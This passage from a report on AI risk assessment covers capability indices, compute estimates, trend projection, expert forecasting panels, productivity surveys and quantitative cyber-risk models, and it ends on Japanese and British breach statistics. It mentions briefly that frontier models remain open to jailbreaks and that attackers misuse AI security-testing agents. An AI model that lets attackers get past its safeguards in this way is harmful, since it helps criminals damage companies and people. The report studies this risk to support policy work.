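METR measures mainly software skills and doesn't cover every model. Its time-horizon page has listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a horizon. Epoch AI's broader Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale.

Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, the index uses item-response theory, a set of methods that examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In the simplest version, each model has an ability and each test a difficulty, and the expected score depends on the difference between them. Suppose models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can be placed on the same scale. Harder tests can be added in the same way when models reach the top scores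 on old ones, so the index can track progress over many years.

The disadvantage, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that the scale has no outside meaning. People understand what a two-hour horizon is, but a model's index score of 150 only places it relative to other models. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 160 doesn't mean a model is twice as capable as one that scores 80.

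Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

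Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, about five index points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra would be worth about one doubling. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times each year, growing about sevenfold, which is almost exactly METR's January rate for models since 2023. The agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation because the rule comes from METR's horizons.

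The rule is also risky to apply to models beyond those used to derive it. One estimate based on Anthropic's version of the index put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Naam's objection applies fully here, because such an estimate uses one benchmark trend to extend another without measuring performance on real work.

An overall index can also hide the ability an assessor cares about. A model could gain five points through better mathematics and be no better at biology. Assessors concerned with a specific danger can best use the index to choose which models to test for it.

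### Estimating training compute

Models become more capable partly because developers train each generation with more computing power, or compute. If growth in compute slowed, outsiders would have an early warning that capability growth might slow too. Outsiders also need to estimate a model's training compute to judge whether it passes the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53.

When the size of the model and of its training data is known, the estimate is:

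compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each training token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training process works out how to improve the model. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, so the formula works well for these models if the developer gives the number of training tokens.

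For a closed model, the assessor usually has to start from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

Suppose, with invented numbers, that company statements and press reports point to 50,000 chips running for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at most, and the assessor assumes that training achieves 40% of that. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the estimate is:

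50,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

This is above California's threshold, but the inputs are guesses. Suppose the number of chips and the length of the run could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the share of peak speed by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel. Combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a total error factor of e^√(0.41² + 0.41² + 0.26²), or about 1.9. The plausible range is then 0.8 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. On this evidence, the assessor can say that the model is probably covered, but can't accuse the company of breaking the law.

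A second method is a useful check only if its inputs come from a different source. If the model were thought to use 800 billion parameters per token and to have trained on 30 trillion tokens, the first formula would give 1.4 × 10^26. This agrees well with the other estimate, but the agreement would add nothing if all the numbers came from the same leaked document.

Both methods probably also miss some of the total compute, because they cover only the main training run. California's threshold also counts later fine-tuning, including the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the recent progress in coding. Some people instead guess a model's compute from its benchmark scores, but those guesses can't be used to explain a trend in capabilities because they already assume a link between compute and scores.

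### Projecting a trend

Forecasts from these trends have been both too high and too low. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) recalls that in early 2025 there were reasonable arguments that horizons would reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours on the tasks METR then used. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by someone who works at METR, noted that the old trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. The writer's forecasts from only a month earlier already seemed much too conservative.

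METR's January figures show how much the choice of trend line mattered. The best model then had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A year's growth would bring that to about 19 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 37 hours with 131 days and 92 hours with 89 days. By November, models had reached about 40 hours. The 131-day line came closest, but METR had changed its tasks by then, and the starting figure could have been anywhere from 3 to 12 hours. The 89-day line, fitted to the most recent and fastest growth, gave more than twice the November figure.

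A projection should therefore start with a range for both the present level and the pace. Suppose an assessor wants to know when models will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 hours. If the estimate for today's models is 40 hours, reaching that level takes two doublings. If the true level today could be half or double the estimate, it takes between one and three.

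| Doubling time | If today's level is 80 hours | If it is 40 hours | If it is 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 10.8 months |
| 131 days | 4.3 months | 8.6 months | 12.9 months |
| 196 days | 6.4 months | 12.9 months | 19.3 months |

Counting from late November 2026, the estimated date falls between March 2027 and mid-2028, most likely in the summer of 2027. This range is wide, but a government can still use it, because a defence that takes three years to build would come too late under every estimate in the table. If the assessor needs 80% reliability, and the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon as in the earlier example, the date is another 3.3 doublings later, or at least a year.

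The assessor should also say what could change the trend. Developers might run short of money, chips or electricity. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figure showed no sign of a slowdown yet.

The trend line could also bend upwards if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some economists attribute much of the recent acceleration to higher spending instead. A straight-line projection doesn't account for such causes, which is one reason to ask experts as well. Forecasters should also report breaks in the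 measurements, such as a change of tasks or a model that passes nearly all of them.

Finally, the assessor should write down in advance what result would prove the projection wrong. On the 131-day line, the best horizon in late August 2027 should be about 170 hours, or between 85 and 340 if today's level is off by a factor of two. A best result of 60 hours on the same tasks would mean that growth had slowed, and 500 hours that it had sped up. The test is valid only if METR has measured the leading models and still has enough tasks that they fail. Otherwise, a low result might only mean that nobody measured the best model, and a high one might again be outside the range the tasks can measure.

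## How to use surveys and expert forecasts

Assessors also use surveys and forecasts, because experts can account for things that a trend line leaves out. Survey answers can be three different kinds of evidence. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% is reporting a belief, which nobody can check in time for it to be useful. A programmer who says that AI doubles her output is reporting an experience, which someone could check by timing her work. A forecaster who gives 60% odds that a model will pass a certain test by December is making a prediction that others can score.

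| Who answers | What the answers show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | What the field believes | Skill at building AI isn't skill at forecasting it |
| Forecasting panels | Predictions, some of which others can score within a year or two | Success on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones |
| People who use AI at work | Reported experience | They have to guess how the work would have gone without AI |
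| The public | Beliefs and worries | Most respondents know little about the technology |

Public opinion polls are mainly useful for judging politics. In spring 2026, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. An assessor can use that gap to gauge how voters might receive a new law, but not to determine which group is right about AI.

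### Asking AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported one of the earlier surveys. About 170 of the 549 people invited (31%) answered. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

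The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is much larger. In October 2023, it collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. The respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

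When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task, the forecast was 2047. When they asked about fully automating every occupation, it was 2116. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Wording also affected the answers about extinction. The median was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power in any way, but 10% for those outcomes resulting specifically from human inability to control AI, even though the first question includes the second.

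*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys and adds that researchers optimistic about AI may be overrepresented. Grace and colleagues checked whether response rates differed between groups of researchers and found that most did not, but that check can't show whether people with strong views about AI's future were more likely to answer.

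The 2023 results are out of date because the respondents had seen GPT-4 but not agents that could work for hours on their own. A newer survey of 350 experts by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2026) was about governance. Respondents feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. The most useful successor for dates and probabilities is a panel that answers new questions every month.

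### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The experts who responded to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. This mix is broader than that of a survey of only AI researchers, though policy researchers have the most weight.

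The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its demanding definition required a commercial system to beat a very good professional at nearly all the desk-based tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, a median date of 2050.

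The experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. News reports could easily drop that assumption and say "experts expect AGI by 2050". The experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Drawing a straight line between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

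*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of harm that the panel began making on 19 May. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by that date.

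The experts also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1% and 10% if it is rapid. No one will be able to check the 2100 estimates for decades, so they are untested beliefs, even though they come from a forecasting panel.

LEAP has also had a serious problem with wording. In 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. A commenter on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, objected, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the error. The institute had asked what share of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality. An expert certain that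 the panel would split 23% rapid, 49% moderate and 28% slow would have answered "23%" while thinking that the rapid scenario had no chance of being the panel's top choice. The institute corrected its report, but the original claim still circulates.

### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with what happened.

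| Question | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
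| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks but badly on revenue. The starting revenue figure was out of date, but this explains only part of the error, because tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given just $19.2 billion.

They also did worse on risk. Epoch AI reports their median odds that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in three areas: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and averages the results:

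(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the three questions closest to a risk assessor's work, the median forecast scored slightly worse than 0.25. Three questions are too few to conclude that the forecasters predict such things badly, but their good forecasts about benchmarks don't guarantee that they can forecast danger.

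LEAP's experts have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though the benchmark's questions change over time. In April 2026, experts predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already 84% of the way from 1.5 hours to the year-end forecast.

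Mathematics brought an even bigger surprise. In summer 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or "substantially assist in solving", one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* quotes the question in full. About a year later, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* covers a dispute over that work, but the forecast question doesn't depend on who deserves the credit. The early solution doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but if the experts had spread that 60% evenly over the 15 years, they would have given only about 4% to the first year.

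These examples overstate how one-sided the errors are. A forecast is proved too slow as soon as progress exceeds it, but a forecast of fast progress can't be proved wrong until its deadline. Scoring a panel halfway through therefore reveals errors by forecasters who were pessimistic about AI progress before errors by those who were optimistic. An assessor should wait for the deadlines, or at least count the optimistic forecasts that are behind schedule.

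### A forecast for 2027 and a case for waiting longer

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, revises its forecasts every few months. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the forecasts as only slightly shorter.

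The revision of 10 November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder. A company that reached it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

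Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level. In their August models, even the most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

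The different methods support one another less than they seem to. Two of the inputs, METR's estimate and a graph of how much research work AI has automated, come from inside Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and couldn't settle why their earlier model had been wrong. To their credit, they published their old forecasts with dates and probabilities, so everyone could see how much their views had changed.

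Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, had argued publicly that human-level AI was several decades away. Epoch AI explains that someone with this view need not expect slow progress on benchmarks. Erdil doubted that benchmarks show much about how close AI is to doing all human work. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later forecast benchmark results about equally well, so their accuracy can't settle the disagreement.

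Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds newer evidence for the sceptical side by comparing benchmarks with real work, as described in the discussion of time horizons. The comparison casts doubt on agents' reliability, but research could still speed up quickly, because an agent that often fails can be useful if people or other agents catch its mistakes.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi takes a position between the two, putting the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Zvi would be surprised, but not shocked, if there were no slowdown and nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. A ministry can plan without choosing between these forecasters by asking which of its plans would fail if the earliest date turned out to be right, and which would waste a lot of money if the latest did.

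### When averaging helps

Averaging works when forecasters make different mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel. If *n* forecasters each have a typical error of *s*, and *r* measures how strongly their errors go together, from 0 to 1, the typical error of their average is:

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Suppose 25 experts are each typically wrong by four years about a date. If their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by 0.8 years. If the correlation between any two experts' errors, *r*, is 0.5, their average is typically wrong by about 2.9 years, which is roughly as accurate as averaging two experts with unrelated errors. Even a thousand experts with the same correlation would only bring the error down to 2.8 years.

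Forecasters who rely on the same information tend to make correlated errors. For example, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's November report the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarmed forecasts from a small circle of people who know each other. Anthropic redacted the report's most important data, so almost none of these forecasters could check its conclusion. If METR's estimate is too high, their forecasts are probably all wrong in the same direction.

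Forecasters may also have been wrong together before the report, so their agreement was weak evidence then and still is. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

When experts draw on the same evidence, an assessor can count sources of evidence instead of people. Ten forecasts that rest on one report should count for little more than one forecast. It also helps to ask each expert for a forecast before any group discussion, and to ask what it would be without the shared report. Forecasts of different events, such as the arrival of an automated coder and the arrival of AGI, shouldn't be averaged together.

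AI systems are now a cheap source of extra forecasts. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, in September 2026, and that an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July suggested AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. But many of these systems use the same few language models and read the same news, so asking ten of them is unlikely to provide ten independent opinions.

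### How far self-reports can miss

Lifland and colleagues start one of their extrapolations from workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and warn that these estimates may be too optimistic. METR showed how large the error can be in a controlled trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed the tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

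The developers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but they believed it had cut their time by about 20% (Dubach, 2026). Outside experts in economics and machine learning were also wrong, having predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

This result describes older tools, though it is often quoted as if it described today's. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, involving 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR (2026) reported more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect.

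METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on six of a developer's ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other four. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will show a saving of 5%, when the real average is 23%.

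A reanalysis partly supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Developers seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). About 37% were academics or PhD students, a quarter were software engineers, and most of the others were researchers, founders or managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked in three different ways how much more value they produced with AI, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times as much.

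Asking people how much faster AI makes their tasks is different from asking how much value it adds to their work. A researcher might use AI to build a chart in one hour instead of three, but might never have bothered with the chart without AI. In that case, AI tripled the speed of the task but added almost no value. An assessor who wants to know whether AI is speeding up research should therefore ask about value, even though people find it harder to estimate.

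The value figures may also be too high. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The two groups were different people, so the results don't contradict each other, but recalled gains are clearly less reliable than measured ones. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

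Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, which could distort the results considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR had emailed 2,000 enthusiasts with a true gain of 3 times and 8,000 ordinary users with a true gain of 1.3 times. If 5% of the enthusiasts and 1.25% of the ordinary users replied, METR would have had 100 answers from each group. The average gain among respondents would be 2.15 times, compared with 1.64 times among everyone emailed, even if nobody exaggerated.

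Time savings measured from records can also overstate the real gain. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff on tasks they did with an AI agent. It treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain because people choose to give agents the tasks that agents do well.

### A checklist for reading or running a survey

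The same six questions are useful for judging someone else's survey and for planning one, such as a ministry's survey of staff who use an AI agent.

1. Whom did the researchers ask? The 421 forecasters for 2025 came mostly through X and a newsletter, and three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. For surveys of productivity, METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers before individual workers.
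2. Who answered? A low response rate matters most when the topic affects who replies. The ministry could phone a random few of the people who ignored its survey and ask them only the main question. It should also keep the survey short, since many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue.
3. What was the exact wording? The panel's question about governments restricting an AI release covered only restrictions before the initial release. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models after their release, so the event didn't count. Anyone running a survey can give two wordings to random halves of the sample and publish both results. The answer options matter too, as the staff survey in Anthropic's risk report showed when its lowest option covered everything below 50%.
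4. What did respondents have at stake? In METR's survey, the median respondent claimed to be willing to give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, but nobody had to pay. METR suggests actually taking the tools away from some people next time. A public bet makes it harder to avoid admitting a mistake. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet against AI's ability to write a paper worthy of a leading journal, and had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Employees who rate their own company's models, or companies that fill in a questionnaire for a safety index, may gain from a particular answer.
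5. How far apart were the answers? On the Millennium Prize question, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less, which the median of 60% conceals. The choice of average matters as well. If nine experts put a disaster at 1% and one puts it at 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%.
6. How have the same people done before? A record requires predictions precise enough to score. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was too vague for that until Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed a testable version, and gave it about a 6% chance. The ministry can build a record of its own by asking staff to estimate how long a few tasks will take with the agent, and then timing them.

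## How to estimate harm from test results and incident records

A ministry can't tell how much damage to expect from a forecast of what models will be able to do, even an accurate one. A model that solves every problem in a hacking test causes harm only if someone decides to attack, gets useful help from the model, finds a way past the victim's defences and reaches something valuable. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no existing cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could enable ransomware attacks that run without a human. The assessor has to supply those links, usually with a risk model.

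### A risk model as a chain

A risk model splits harm into quantities that people can estimate separately. For cyberattacks, a simple version is:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of this kind in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). One covers ransomware groups of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand payment. In the baseline, attackers get no useful help from AI.

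| Link in the chain | Best estimate | Plausible range (5% to 95%) | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | Security firms' counts of ransomware gangs, narrowed by assumptions |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | An estimate of staff time, court cases and gangs' victim numbers |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | A separate range for each step | Security firms' reports and expert judgement |
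| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery, plus any ransom | Mainly a survey of companies' IT managers |

Multiplying the best estimates gives about $102 million a year. As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransom income in their model to cover all ransomware crews and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million in ransoms that victims worldwide paid in 2024.

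The 6.4% is itself the product of the success rates of nine steps, which Murray and colleagues took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The hardest steps are running the attackers' code (50%), getting in (60%), moving to other machines (65%) and gaining administrator rights (70%). The other five each succeed 80% to 90% of the time. Although every step succeeds at least half the time, only about one attempt in 16 gets through all nine. If AI raised the 50% step to 75%, the overall success rate would rise by half, but raising a 90% step to 100% would increase it by only about a ninth. A high test score therefore matters most when it is for a skill that attackers lack.

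Each probability has to be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. Attackers skilled enough to break in are more likely than average to manage the next step, so multiplying the average success rates of the steps would underestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can use everything an AI can do, because even frontier models remain prone to jailbreaks. An assessor who trusts a model's safeguards more can add a step for the chance that an attacker gets past them.

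### Records that can fill in the chain

Four kinds of public record are useful for estimating harm, but none includes the total number of attempts, users or conversations needed to turn a count into a rate.

| Record | Coverage | Selection bias | Missing denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Harms involving AI that became public | Favours dramatic cases and misses harms whose victims never learned that AI was involved | All the uses of AI that caused no harm |
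| Developers' misuse reports | Cases that a company found among its own users and chose to publish | Misses undetected misuse and everything done with downloaded models | The number of accounts checked and the share of misuse caught |
| Official cyber statistics | Attacks that victims reported by law or when asking for help | Misses attacks that nobody noticed, and seldom records whether AI played a part | Failed attempts and the number of organisations at risk |
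| Public conversation collections, such as WildChat | What some users asked a chatbot | Covers people who agreed to share their chats, which criminals rarely do | All the conversations that nobody shared |

If a developer bans 500 accounts for hacking in one quarter and 1,000 in the next, misuse may have doubled, the developer may have twice as many users, or a better filter may be catching twice the share of offenders, and only the developer knows which. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya found that companies offering hosted models monitor for abuse, but found little evidence that they publish summaries of what they see. Pratt and Tanjaya have an interest in better reporting because their employer, Partnership on AI, was the founding partner of the AI Incident Database, but the lack of published summaries is easy to confirm.

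Each type of record is useful for different links. A misuse report can show that a certain kind of attacker exists and which steps they use AI for, as Anthropic's September 2026 cases of scientists working on biological weapons did. Assessors can search incident databases for routes to harm they hadn't thought of. Collections of conversations give an idea of how ordinary people use chatbots, but finding no attack plans in one provides little reassurance.

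Official statistics are the best source for attempts and losses, though they have gaps. For example, *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*, from New Zealand's NCSC, omits from some categories the incidents that needed specialist technical support, which may well be the serious ones. The chance of success is the hardest part to estimate from any record, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often don't notice them.

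### Japan's surge in breach reports

Businesses in Japan reported 212 leaks of personal information from cyberattacks in July 2026, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. The daily rate in October was about five times September's. The figures come from the government's privacy regulator and leave out finance and telecoms firms.

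An assessor's conclusion depends on which total the reports are compared with. *Double Trouble*, an article on Nippon.com, compares the 2,094 reports from April to mid-October with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. The regulator also published a figure of 19,417 for that year, but it covers breaches of all kinds, many of them mistakes such as a pharmacy handing documents to the wrong person (Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*). Comparing 2,094 with 19,417 would make the problem appear to have shrunk.

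One attack can also produce many reports. Listed companies and their subsidiaries announced 85 leaks in the first full week of November, 56 of them through a single email-delivery service, according to ASCII's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！ あなたが選ぶ2026年の重大サイバー事件トップ5は？* (2026). The following week's total was 14. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes an October ransomware attack on one cloud provider that disabled services for 495 clients. If an attack like that exposed every client's data, it could produce more than half as many reports as the regulator received in those 16 days.

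The number of people affected is even less reliable. The regulator's total of 260 million is more than twice Japan's population, so it must count many people more than once. After a breach at a supplier to the IT company NTT Data, the railway group Kintetsu reported 2,678 affected buyers of its bonds, and a broker that had sold those bonds reported 1,169. Mynavi News' *NTTデータ委託先への不正アクセス、楽天証券や近鉄など影響を受けた企業一覧* (2026) warns against adding such figures together, because they overlap.

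A cluster of announcements also doesn't prove that attacks surged at that time, because weeks or months can pass between a break-in and its discovery, as Mynavi News' *【一覧】焼肉きんぐ、第一生命、佐川急便……9月末から相次いだ不正アクセスを整理* (2026) cautions. MM Research Institute separately counted 454 leaks from January to September, 49% more than a year earlier, and another 31 by 13 October (*Surging Cyberattacks Target Data of Smaller Japanese Companies* (2026)). Its October rate is only about 40% above its average for the previous nine months, while the regulator's is more than seven times its average for April to September. The institute may learn of leaks later than the regulator, but until someone explains the difference, the size of the jump is uncertain.

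None of these counts records whether the attackers used AI. *Double Trouble* describes AI as "thought" to be behind many of the breaches, and an expert quoted by the Straits Times said recent incidents "appear" to involve it. Britain has somewhat better evidence, because its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) looks at how attacks work. In November it reported a significant rise since September in attacks using AI agents built for security testing (Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*). The attackers exploited known kinds of weakness, but worked faster, more persistently and at low cost. The rise coincided with the arrival of free versions of such tools, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch story. That timing supports a link with AI, though investigators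 will also find more AI use once they start looking for it.

Unlike Japan's figures, Britain's latest yearly count is lower than the one before. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 (Sims, in *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*), but only 80 in the year to August 2026 (ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*). The later period ended just before the autumn rise, and an assessor should check whether the definition changed before calling this a fall. Anyone who presents the Japanese surge as a worldwide trend should also report the British figures.

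### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

To add AI to their baseline, Murray and colleagues matched each uncertain link with one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. They then asked experts to imagine attackers with an AI that could solve a given task and every easier one, and to estimate, for example, how likely those attackers would be to get into a company's network.

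Some matches are weak. The researchers linked ransom negotiation to Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, but skill at breaking codes has little to do with persuading a victim to pay. They acknowledged that neither benchmark suits that step.

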